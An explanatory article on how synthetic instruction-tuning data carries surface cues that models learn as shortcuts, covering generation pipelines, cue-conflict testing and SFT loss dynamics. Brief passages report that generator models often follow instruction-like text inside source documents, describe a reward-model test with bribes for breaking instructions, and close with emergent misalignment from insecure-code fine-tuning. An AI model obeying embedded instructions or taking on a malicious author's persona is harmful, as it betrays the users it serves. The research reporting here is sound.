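# Overfitting to surface patterns in synthetic instruction-tuning data

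## Instruction tuning, synthetic data and surface cues

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, has learned a lot of grammar, facts and techniques, but it continues text and does not reliably carry out requests. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's 2020 base model, GPT-3, written definitions of 119 language tasks. GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text, and it kept going after the answer should have ended.

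Instruction tuning is the usual remedy, in which developers collect pairs of instructions and desired responses and train the model further to reproduce each response token by token. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The effect of instruction tuning on a model depends partly on the training method. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-token probabilities of tuned models with those of their base models. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the probabilities differed mainly in the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence. When training adjusted all the parameters, they differed throughout the response. The study used LLaMA-2-generation models tuned on open datasets, and its finding may not carry over to the far larger training runs of 2026. It still suggests that some of what a model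 learns from instruction pairs is style, such as how to open an answer, how long to make it and which phrases to favour.

### Why models write the training pairs

Writing the pairs is slow work for people. It takes imagination to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, and human-written collections tend to concentrate on a few popular tasks. Their alternative was synthetic instruction data, meaning pairs that a model writes wholly or in part. They started with 175 tasks of their own. At each step, a program put eight instructions from the growing pool into a prompt as examples, and GPT-3 wrote new ones. The program kept a new instruction only if its wording was different enough from every instruction already in the pool, and GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for it. This produced 52,445 instructions.

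In a sample of 200 examples checked by one author, the instruction made sense in 92% of cases, but the output was correct in only 58%, and just 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Training GPT-3 on this material nevertheless raised its score on the 119 tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human annotations, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues noted that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly right. This suggests, but does not prove, that much of the gain came from the examples' form.

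The same experiment produced an early example of an unwanted pattern. When GPT-3 invented inputs for a classification task, it tended to write inputs with the same label. For a task on spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. A model could do well on such data by answering "correct" every time. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 choose the label first and write an input to fit it.

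A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford applied the idea at low cost in *Alpaca*. They used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the generator (the model that writes the data). It wrote 52,000 pairs for less than $500, and fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them cost under $100. In a small blind comparison judged by five members of the team, Alpaca won 90 times and its generator 89. Alpaca also picked up the generator's habits. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues traced to the short outputs of text-davinci-003.

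Developers no longer use synthetic data only to save money. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes the success of synthetic data in fine-tuning to the large amounts of targeted material it can supply where human annotation is expensive or slow. Developers also use it to fill particular gaps in a model's abilities. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for phones and similar devices whose developers added 116,600 synthetic examples for this purpose.

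Much of this material now comes from document-grounded generation, in which a model reads a source text and writes questions, answers or both from it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset that includes question-answer pairs drawn from undergraduate and graduate texts. *It's All Training* (2026) expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text and trained models on that text alone, with no separate tuning stage.

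Training on synthetic data often gives good results. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), small models trained on synthetic pairs clearly beat models trained on an equal amount of the original seed data, on every dataset tried. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that synthetic questions seeded from the training sets of public benchmarks raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, but barely changed its mathematics results. The synthetic questions followed the answer format of those benchmarks as well as their subject matter, so the GPQA gain may reflect both better science and greater familiarity with the form of the test, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

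### The skill, the cue and the shortcut

An invented example makes the problem easier to see. A developer wants a model that can answer questions about a text, and has a generator write many thousands of questions from encyclopedia passages. One passage reads:

> The Orrin Bridge opened in 1874. The carpenter Tom Hale built its first deck. After a flood destroyed it in 1891, the engineer Clara Voss designed a steel replacement.

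The generator produces the question "Which engineer designed a replacement in steel?" and the answer "Clara Voss". Six of the question's seven words come from the third sentence. Suppose that for nearly all the other questions, too, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

The intended skill is to work out what the question asks and find the part of the passage that answers it. The wording shared by the question and the passage is a surface cue, a feature of form that correlates with the right response in the training data but doesn't make it right. Voss is the answer because she designed the second deck, and she would still be the answer if the question used none of the passage's words. A model may instead learn a shortcut, a rule that uses the cue in place of the skill. Here, the shortcut is to pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question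 and return the name in it.

Real data can look much like this. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) examined SQuAD, a large set of questions that people wrote while reading Wikipedia passages. For 76.3% of the questions, the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question. BiDAF, a question-answering network of the time, had an F1 score of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. F1 measures how closely the words of the given answer match those of the correct one. The gap is consistent with a word-matching shortcut but does not establish one. The questions that simple rules could not solve more often required outside knowledge or reasoning across several sentences, so they would be harder even for a model that did not use the shortcut.

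### Memorising, overfitting and shortcuts

People use "overfitting" for several different failures, and the usual test catches only some of them.

A model memorises a single example when it stores the pair itself. When asked about the steel replacement, it still answers "Clara Voss" after someone has changed the name in the passage. A model can memorise examples this way and still perform well in general. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports extracting material resembling the fine-tuning data from an already tuned model, then using it to train OLMo 2 7B, an open base model. The resulting model came close to the original tuned model on most benchmarks, with the exception of IFE. Retained training examples are a concern for privacy or ownership, but they are little evidence of whether the model has the skill.

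A model overfits in the ordinary sense when it fails to generalize from its training examples to new ones from the same distribution. The standard check is a same-distribution test, in which the developer holds out some of the generated questions, trains the model on the rest and scores it on the held-out ones. An overfitted model does well on the training questions and noticeably worse on the held-out ones.

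A model that has learned a shortcut passes that check because the held-out questions came from the same generator and contain the same cue, so word matching works as well on them as it did in training. Suppose that for 95% of questions, the answer is in the sentence whose words best match the question. A model that only matches words can then score up to 95%, the same score as a model that answers from the passage's meaning but gets 5% of questions wrong. Testing on more questions from the same source, however many, will not reliably distinguish the two.

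Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, drew this distinction for neural networks in general. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It sorted new pictures of the same kind easily. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was what mattered. Applied to the bridge questions, their scheme gives roughly this pattern:

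| What the model has learned | Training questions | New questions from the same generator | Questions on which the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule fitted only to the training pairs | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| The word-matching shortcut | Mostly right | Mostly right | Wrong |
| The intended skill | Right | Right | Right |

Pattern overfitting, a broader term, means that a model adapts to the recurring format and style of its training data in a way that harms its performance elsewhere. It includes habits that are not rules for finding an answer, such as always writing answers of the same length. A test drawn from the same distribution as the training data can miss these habits too.

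### Four kinds of distribution shift

A shortcut becomes visible only under a distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the training data and the inputs a model receives later. Four kinds of shift matter here, and a model can handle one and fail on another.

*New wording* changes the words but not the task. "Who planned the new metal roadway?" has the same answer as the generator's question about the bridge, but shares almost no words with the sentence that contains the answer. The dataset in *DuoRC* (2018) does this on a large scale by pairing questions with a reworded version of the text, so answering a question about a "hand gun" may require finding a sentence about a "revolver".

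For a model trained on passages about bridges and battles, *a new topic* could be kidney disease or tenancy law. The task stays the same, and the cue may too. If a medical question still repeats the words of its source sentence, word matching still works, so success on the new topic is not evidence that the model hasn't learned the shortcut.

*A new kind of task* requires a different operation, such as summarising the passage or checking whether it contradicts a newspaper report. Being good at picking out a sentence is of limited use for these tasks.

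*A new situation* keeps the familiar form of request but changes the circumstances that determine the right response. The simplest case is a question the passage doesn't answer. "Which engineer designed a replacement in copper?" shares most of its words with the third sentence, but the right response is that the passage mentions no such thing. *It's All Training* includes such cases by making 20% of its generated queries call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, arguing that a model trained only on answerable questions learns to always answer.

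In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts to test reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. In one shift, the prompt offers a bribe for breaking the instruction. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instruction pairs often chose the wrong response for these prompts.

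### Setting the cue against the skill

A stricter method than removing the cue with new wording is to keep the cue and make it point to the wrong answer. For the bridge passage, one such question is "Whose work was the second deck?" Four of its six words occur in the sentence about the first deck, so word matching gives Tom Hale. The correct answer is Clara Voss, whose sentence shares only "the" with the question. A cue-conflict test consists of examples like this, in which the surface cue and the intended skill call for different responses. Mistakes therefore help identify the cause, since "Tom Hale" points to word matching, whereas "1874" would suggest a different problem.

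The test needs a control, because the conflicting question may also be harder to understand. The tester can reword the sentence about Hale to "The carpenter Tom Hale built the original planking" and ask the same question again. If the model now answers correctly, the overlapping words probably misled it the first time.

Sugawara and colleagues reported a similar result. BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD but 50.4 on AddSent, a version of SQuAD with distracting sentences added to the passages. For the AddSent questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, they then deleted every other sentence from the passage, and BiDAF's score on those questions rose from 58.2 to 81.1. BiDAF could evidently extract the answer once the competing sentences were gone.

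A model can learn several shortcuts at once. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained two BERT-family language models on questions that could be answered with any of three shortcuts: looking in the first sentence, matching words, or finding the only phrase of the right type (such as the only date for a "when" question). They then tested the models on questions where only one of the three still worked. Scores were highest when only the first-sentence shortcut worked. But the models also did better when only word matching worked than when no shortcut did, and Shinoda and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a mixture of shortcuts. A model that passes one cue-conflict test may therefore be relying on a different cue.

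### What the evidence has to settle

To show that a cue in synthetic data damages a model, a researcher has to establish that the cue is in the data, that the model uses it, and that using it does harm under distribution shift. Each of these can be true without the next, as the research on word overlap illustrates.

Surface cues in synthetic data vary by generator, so a cue found in one generator's output has to be checked for separately in another's. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, found that four question generators from before the era of large language models all repeated more of the passage's words than the human-written questions they had learned from. Newer systems show signs of the same tendency. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), exam questions written with ChatGPT's help resembled the course textbook more closely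 than the instructor's own did, at 0.21 against 0.14 on the study's similarity measure. *IntelliAsk* (2026) checked a different cue and found that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, like human reviewers, did not lean heavily on a research paper's introduction when they wrote questions about it.

Training on synthetic data does not always harm a model, even when the data clearly contains the surface cue. Shinoda and colleagues added the output of their four generators to the training data of two BERT models and tested the models on questions with little word overlap. They described the effect as frequently harmful, but in their results exact match fell in nine of 16 comparisons and rose in the other seven.

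Good results under one distribution shift can make a model seem to generalize better than it does. Clymer and colleagues trained a reward model to judge answers to Python programming instructions, and it then judged answers to questions on American history with 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Their more carefully constructed examples suggested that the reward models tended to prefer responses that read like ordinary internet text, rather than having a general grasp of what it means to follow an instruction. On most of the extreme shifts, this preference happened to pick out the better answer.

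## How texts are turned into instruction data

Document-grounded generation usually follows the same steps. Developers cut a source text into pieces, a generator picks something in one piece and writes a question about it, a model answers the question from the same piece, and a filter removes faulty question-answer pairs. Each step can add unintended regularities.

Suppose the encyclopedia article on the invented Orrin Bridge opens with the three sentences about Hale, the flood and Voss. A table of yearly tolls comes next, then a section on Voss's other bridges.

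### From a passage to a question and an answer

A web page needs cleaning before a generator can use it. The pipeline in *Genie* (2024) loads Wikipedia pages in a browser, strips out headers, footers and sidebars, and converts the rest to Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings, lists and tables. It then splits each page into passages following its table of contents. Self-study, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2025, ignores layout and takes random windows of 512 to 4,096 tokens. With either method, a question can cover only what one piece contains. If the opening of the bridge article and its toll table end up in different pieces, the generator won't write a question about whether tolls rose after the flood.

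Random windows also overlap, so a generator may receive the same sentence many times and other text too rarely. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, found that the original self-study sampling under-represented facts in longer, denser sections. They instead sampled each document in proportion to its length.

The generator then picks something to ask about, usually without guidance on which facts matter. People also have habits in choosing what to ask. In SQuAD, whose questions were written by people, 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage, according to *Look at the First Sentence* (2020). The proportion is similar in the development set, which researchers use for testing (3,637 of 10,570), so a mild preference for opening sentences would barely lower a model's score.

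Generators tend to omit small details. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, inspected 200 facts that were lost when a model rewrote Wikipedia passages or turned them into questions. People, organisations and places mentioned only in passing were often missing, as were single rows of tables and lists. For example, the questions might cover an award but not who won it in a given year. Dates often lost their day and month. Questions generated from the bridge article would probably cover Voss and the flood but not the toll in 1883.

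The same team sampled facts from the source articles and checked how many appeared in the generated text. With two established methods, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, 73% and 77% did. For articles with 100 or more facts, the shares were 61.2% and 66.5%. Both methods produce pretraining data, some of it as questions and answers, so the figures may differ for instruction data.

The developers' prompt shapes the wording of the generated questions. For each question, a self-study program picks one of five prompt types at random. Some versions of the factual prompt require the generator to include names, titles and dates, so that someone without the text could still answer. The prompt for restructured information supplies most of the sentence, with gaps for the section, the document and a randomly chosen format such as JSON or YAML, so thousands of requests can share one opening. Generators also tend to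 repeat the passage's words in their questions.

A model, often the one that wrote the question, then answers it from the same piece of text. The resulting pairs have a uniform question-answer format, and nearly every question can be answered from the text because the generator was given that text when it wrote the question. The answers sometimes depart from the source, however. In self-study data for nine financial reports, Hardalov and colleagues counted 688 different numbers, of which 41% appeared in the reports, 37% were calculated, 13% were rounded or reformatted versions of real figures, and 9% were invented.

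Filters catch some of the faults, but they cannot restore a fact that no question covers. Wang and colleagues at Tencent had a model check each extracted fact against its source, removed repeated questions and kept at most two questions per fact. Without the fact check, a trained 7-billion-parameter model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell only slightly, from 5.63% to 5.49%.

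### When a human text serves as the response

Instruction backtranslation reverses part of this process. A model writes an instruction to match a human-written text, which becomes the response. For example, the opening paragraph of the bridge article could become the response to "Give me a short history of the Orrin Bridge."

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with 3,200 human-written instruction-response pairs. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs to predict the instruction from the response, then used it to write instructions for 502,133 web texts, each a portion of a page that followed a heading. Another copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, rated every new pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a better model on the best-rated pairs and the original ones, then used that model to rate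 the new pairs again.

Training on unrated pairs did not improve the model, no matter how many Li and colleagues added, but the model kept improving as they added more of the best-rated pairs. The final 65-billion-parameter model beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. A LLaMA model of the same size trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples won 62.7%.

Backtranslation avoids one source of uniformity in document-grounded generation, because the responses come from many human writers instead of one model. It also gives the generator fewer choices, since the whole text becomes the response and the instruction has to fit it. But the responses are still limited to what the web texts contain. The final model did badly on instructions that demand a special format, such as ASCII art, and Li and colleagues thought better coverage of unusual outputs would help.

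The rating step also favored pairs with shorter instructions. Instructions averaged 352 characters across all the pairs but 115 among the 41,821 best-rated ones, much closer to the human-written set's average of 148. The ratings may have reflected quality, resemblance to the examples the rating model had learned from, or both.

Li and colleagues also labelled the two kinds of data, adding "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to the human-written pairs and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to the web pairs. A model trained with these labels and given both at test time won 66.5% of comparisons, against 60.0% for a model trained and tested without them. The standard errors are about three points each, so the benefit is uncertain. In principle, though, labels let a model keep the style of web pages separate from that of an assistant.

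Later versions of the method lost some of the variety of human writing. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), Llama-2-70B-chat rewrites each web text "as if written by an AI Assistant". *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) goes further by having a model draft its own response to the instruction and then revise it with information from the page. The revised responses improved results on knowledge and question-answering tasks, but they are written largely in the model's style.

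*Suri* (2024) keeps the human text, which can be very long, as the response and uses GPT-4-turbo to write an instruction from it. Each instruction has a main goal and about ten constraints that the text satisfies. The instructions are detailed, but they all have the same outline. Their constraints also describe a text that already exists, whereas a person who asks for a new text may set constraints that are vague or that conflict.

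### Which parts of a text generators ask about

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the generator's choices. It applied self-study to three document collections: the source file of *Cartridges*, the paper that introduced the procedure (about 20,000 tokens); ten fictional patient records from the LongHealth benchmark (114,000 tokens); and 16 language-research papers from the QASPER benchmark (98,000 tokens). The five prompt types called for factual questions, summaries, restructured information, practical applications and open-ended conversation. The generators were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 4 and 32 billion parameters. The budget was about 4,000 questions and other requests for the *Cartridges* paper and 65,000 for each of the larger collections.

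To trace each question to its source, the researchers had Qwen3-32B copy the shortest passages that the question depended on, up to three. They inspected a sample by hand and used GPT-5.5 as an independent check. On the *Cartridges* paper, 13.3% of the smaller generator's questions had no reliable support in the text, and another 13.8% still contained unfilled gaps from the prompt. The larger generator filled in every gap, but 11.8% of its questions on that paper still lacked support.

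Together, the questions drew on 93.0 to 94.2% of the *Cartridges* paper, 75.5 to 86.4% of LongHealth and 78.4 to 81.6% of QASPER. Most of this coverage came early in the run, and later questions mostly reused the same text. The larger generator showed the same pattern.

Some slowing is unavoidable once questions have covered most of a text, and would occur even if passages were chosen at random. It is more revealing that, within a single prompt type, many passages supported no question while many others repeatedly supported the same kind. On LongHealth, the budget allowed more than one question for every two tokens, yet between 14% and 25% of the text never supported any. Some of that text may contain nothing worth asking about.

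Different types of prompt often drew questions from the same parts of a text. Alimaskina and colleagues measured this overlap for each pair of prompt types by dividing the amount of text that both used by the amount that either used. A value of 1 means that the two used exactly the same text. The average was 0.55 to 0.68 on the *Cartridges* paper and 0.39 to 0.46 on the longer collections. They concluded that some passages attract questions whatever the prompt. Chance may explain part of the overlap, since two prompt types that each used a random three quarters of a text would score 0.60.

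One test gives clearer evidence that extra prompt types do not always add coverage. The researchers made a 600-cell table and had Qwen3-32B write 5,000 questions with each prompt type.

| Prompt type | Cells reached, of 600 | Questions without support in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 504 | 0.5% |
| Summary | 385 | 47.8% |
| Restructured information | 187 | 62.9% |
| Practical application | 19 | 56.4% |
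| Open-ended conversation | 0 | 90.4% |

A developer who rotated through all five types to increase diversity would fill much of the dataset with questions that cannot be answered from the table. The factual prompt was still producing questions about new cells when the test ended.

### How presentation redirects the questions

The appearance of a passage also affects whether a generator produces questions about it. With Qwen3-4B, 67% to 85% of the regions addressed by questions contained markup, depending on the prompt type, and 68% to 90% contained dense numbers. These percentages are weak evidence on their own, because markup and numbers may be just as common in the rest of the text.

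Alimaskina and colleagues therefore ran a direct test on the *Cartridges* paper. In each window, they selected a short, inconspicuous paragraph and, without changing it, added the line "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above it. The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. This shows that a change outside the paragraph can redirect the questions, but the generator may have responded to the meaning of the added line as well as to its capital letters.

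The largest effect came from page markup. Programs that extract text from web pages and PDFs often leave fragments of code behind, and the researchers imitated this by inserting copies of an HTML-like block throughout the documents. Because self-study samples overlapping windows, 30 copies in a collection were enough for more than half of the sampled windows to contain at least half of a block.

Six generators from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, then wrote questions in the usual way. For several combinations of generator and prompt type, 77 to 94% of questions on the *Cartridges* paper were based on the inserted block, as were 55 to 85% on LongHealth and 56 to 88% on QASPER. Factual and restructuring prompts were usually the most affected, and the problem also occurred with larger generators.

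Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary datasets. The researchers planted the block, and real leftovers may be rarer or less conspicuous. Besides tags, the block also contained made-up identifiers, numerical claims and repeated names, which are the kinds of details the factual prompts require a generator to include. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the markup from that of the details inside it.

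### Choosing the target in advance

Alimaskina and colleagues tried two changes to the procedure. In one, the generator had to write four questions at once, each about a different aspect of the window. In the other, a program assigned every question a target sentence, and the generator received the preceding text only as background. The table gives the share of questions that drew on the inserted markup, averaged over the six generators.

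| Procedure | *Cartridges* paper | LongHealth | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-study | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Four different questions at once | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| Fixed target sentence | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Specifying the target sentence in advance worked better on average than asking for four questions, but with Llama 3.1 8B, asking for four questions did slightly better on two of the three collections. Specifying the sentence does not help when that sentence is leftover markup, so the text still needs cleaning.

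A generator that works from one sentence at a time is unlikely to produce questions that span several sentences. For example, "How many years did the first bridge stand?" needs the opening date from the first sentence about the Orrin Bridge and the date of the flood from the third. Alimaskina and colleagues acknowledged this drawback but did not measure it. Training may also encourage the word-matching shortcut if every answer sits in a single sentence. A developer who adopts the remedy would be wise to mix in questions that need several sentences.

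A target can also be a fact instead of a sentence. Wang and colleagues at Tencent built a pipeline in which a model first extracts individual facts from an article, with separate prompts for prose, lists, tables and numbers. For each question, the generator receives one fact as the required answer, the surrounding text, and any related sections the fact depends on. The resulting data contained 85.1% of the sampled source facts, and 82.5% for articles with 100 facts or more. What gets left out now depends on the extraction step, which found 87.6% of all facts and 82.4% of those in lists and tables in a check of 500 articles.

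*Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea without source documents. A program draws two skills, such as critical thinking and system design, at random from a list, and a model writes an instruction that requires both. A list of 500 skills gives about 125,000 pairs. Random selection prevents the model from repeating the combinations it would produce most often, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote the list, so any skill it omitted is missing from the data.

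All these measures concern the questions. When models write the answers, they also often follow instruction-like text inside the source. Filtering out such text beforehand greatly reduces this.

### From the generated data to a trained model

Alimaskina and colleagues measured only the generated data and did not train a model on it, so their results show which parts of a text the questions draw on most, but not whether this imbalance makes a trained model worse. Three other studies trained models on generated data and mostly tested how well the models recalled facts.

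Hardalov and colleagues used the same self-study procedure. For each document, they trained a cartridge, a small store of numbers that Qwen3-8B can use in place of the text, and left the model itself unchanged. In the training data for a Lockheed Martin report, 80 of 92 samples stated that operating profit had fallen by $264 million, but only 3 to 5% included the yearly sales figures from a table in the same report. The model gave wrong answers to all four test questions that needed those sales figures.

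Across nine documents and 28 questions, the link between coverage and accuracy was weaker. For 13 of the 15 questions answered correctly, every number needed appeared in at least a quarter of the training samples. The same was true of six of the 13 questions answered incorrectly. In one case, the system recalled the right kind of figure but attached it to the wrong stock index. With so few questions, the exact threshold means little, but the pattern suggests that frequent coverage helps without guaranteeing a correct answer.

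Better data raised accuracy on a set of financial documents from 55.9% to 64.7%, close to the 66.8% that Qwen3-8B reached when given the full text. Most of the gain came after switching to a larger model to write the questions and having it produce 20 at a time. Because these changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain was due to coverage and how much to better questions. Sampling documents in proportion to their length added the last two percentage points.

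Wang and colleagues at Tencent ran a better-controlled comparison, though in continued pretraining rather than instruction tuning. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answer pairs about all the extracted facts and another on pairs about half of them, with more questions per fact so that the amount of training was equal. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the model scored 27.0% with all the facts and 24.8% with half. It had scored 23.1% before this training. The result is consistent with wider coverage improving performance, but the team does not claim that its measurements prove a causal link.

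The omissions also seem to matter most for obscure subjects. With the full mixture of formats, training on selected facts beat the WRAP method by 5.7 and 5.9 points for the two least-read groups of Wikipedia subjects. For subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, all the methods scored within two points of the untrained model. A test of mainly popular subjects would therefore miss most of the damage.

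*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) provides evidence that coverage is not the whole explanation. It compared synthetic question-answer pairs with Active Reading, in which a model proposes its own ways of studying a document, such as paraphrasing it or linking it to other knowledge. A Llama model judged whether the generated material contained the answer to each of 100 test questions. The question-answer pairs contained the answer most often, but models trained on them did worse than models trained on the Active Reading material. The pairs about any one document were also worded very similarly, even when there were few of them.

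## How training rewards a cue that stands in for a skill

Whether a model comes to rely on a surface cue depends on how supervised fine-tuning scores its predictions and on what the model could do before that training.

### What the loss measures

For an instruction *x* and a desired response *y*, the SFT loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gives the response's tokens, based on the instruction and the correct earlier tokens:

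> L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A token to which the model assigns probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.05 adds 3.00. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. Many programs average the loss over the tokens instead of summing it, which changes the scale but not the argument.

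SFT changes the model most where the response is least expected. Before it computes probabilities, the model gives every token a raw score, called a logit. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the loss pushes up the logit of the desired token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is 0.05 for a token at 0.95 and 0.95 for a token at 0.05. An unexpected token may be what the developer wanted to teach, but it may also be an arbitrary word choice or a mistake, and the strength of the push depends only on p in every case.

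The loss also does not depend on why a prediction succeeds. A model can lower its loss by using any feature of the instruction or the earlier tokens that helps predict the next token, such as the meaning of a question or its word overlap with one sentence of a passage.

### A worked example

Suppose each of the dataset's invented questions about the Orrin Bridge has two candidate answers, such as Tom Hale and Clara Voss. The two are equally likely to be right, and for simplicity each is a single token. A model that cannot tell which is right gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is 0.69 nats.

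Now suppose that word overlap points to the right name in 95% of the training questions. The best prediction from overlap alone gives that name a probability of 0.95. The average loss is then

> −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 nats

The cue has removed 0.49 of the original 0.69 nats. Learning to understand the passage as well can save at most the remaining 0.20.

| Test of the cue-only model | Accuracy | Average loss (guessing: 0.69) |
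|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution test | 95% | 0.20 |
| Cue unrelated to the answer | 50% | 1.52 |
| Cue-conflict test | 0% | 3.00 |

On the last two tests, the model's loss is higher than guessing would give, because the model assigns high probability to the answers predicted by a rule that no longer works.

However, the complete skill would bring the loss to zero, so a model that can learn it would still lower its loss by doing so. Much depends on whether the model learns the cue or the skill first. At the start of training, every question pushes the right answer up with a strength of 0.5. Once the model relies on the cue, the push falls to 0.05 on questions where the cue works and rises to 0.95 on the others. The average over the dataset is then 0.095, about a fifth of what it was, and half of that comes from the one question in twenty where the cue fails. If the cue worked on every question,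 almost no push would remain to teach the skill.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, and the network then sorted the animals by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example with two classes of points on a plane. A small network used both coordinates to tell the classes apart. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate.

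Both experiments used simple classifiers. A pretrained language model already has many abilities, which can make either the cue or the skill easier to learn.

### Choosing among abilities the model already has

Pretraining text is full of questions with answers, copied phrases and worked solutions, so a base model can probably match words, and understand a passage to some extent, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may mostly change how readily it does each. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong et al., 2026) describes this as a dominant view in the field. The best-known evidence for it is that a base model can become a capable assistant after fine-tuning on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which seem far too few to teach so many abilities from scratch.

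In a more extreme test, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, had base models generate text from only the marker that opens a document, then trained the models on about five million tokens of it. No stronger model supplied answers, and nobody checked the text for correctness. Qwen2.5-0.5B still improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on the same amount of ordinary text did not reproduce these gains. The largest improvement on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, soon faded.

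LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained in the same way, did not improve at mathematics and got worse at code. This fits the idea that this kind of training can only bring out abilities a model learned in pretraining, but two small models are weak evidence.

Zhao and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the OLMo 2 models and Mistral-7B layer by layer to find where the network had changed. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 (the maximum is 1) for most of the layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last one. When the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on other data, the parameters changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

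These measurements fit the idea that fine-tuning leaves most of the processing alone and mainly changes how the model turns it into words. But the layers that change most are not the most useful ones to train. Training extra parameters in one block of intermediate layers gave OLMo 2 7B a score of 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when the parameters were spread over all the layers. Restricting training to the last fifth of the layers lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 19% to 13.5%. Swapping blocks of layers between base and tuned models was even less conclusive, changing scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by only 0.001 to 0.003. The study shows where the network changes, but it cannot show whether a change brings out an old ability or adds a new one.

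If the selection view is broadly right, it explains why instruction tuning works so quickly. Making an existing behaviour somewhat more likely can lower the loss on thousands of examples at once. The same change also applies to inputs unlike any of those examples. A model that has become more likely to copy from the most similar sentence may do so with a tenancy contract as well as an encyclopedia article.

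Unintended generalisation can reach much further than that. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this by treating a response as a mixture over personas, the kinds of author that the model can imitate:

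> P(response | prompt) = Σ P(response | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Every example in the data contained vulnerable code written by a malicious author who hid the flaw. Training could lower the loss by making that persona more likely on every prompt, and nothing in the data distinguished this from learning only the coding task. When the examples presented the same code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

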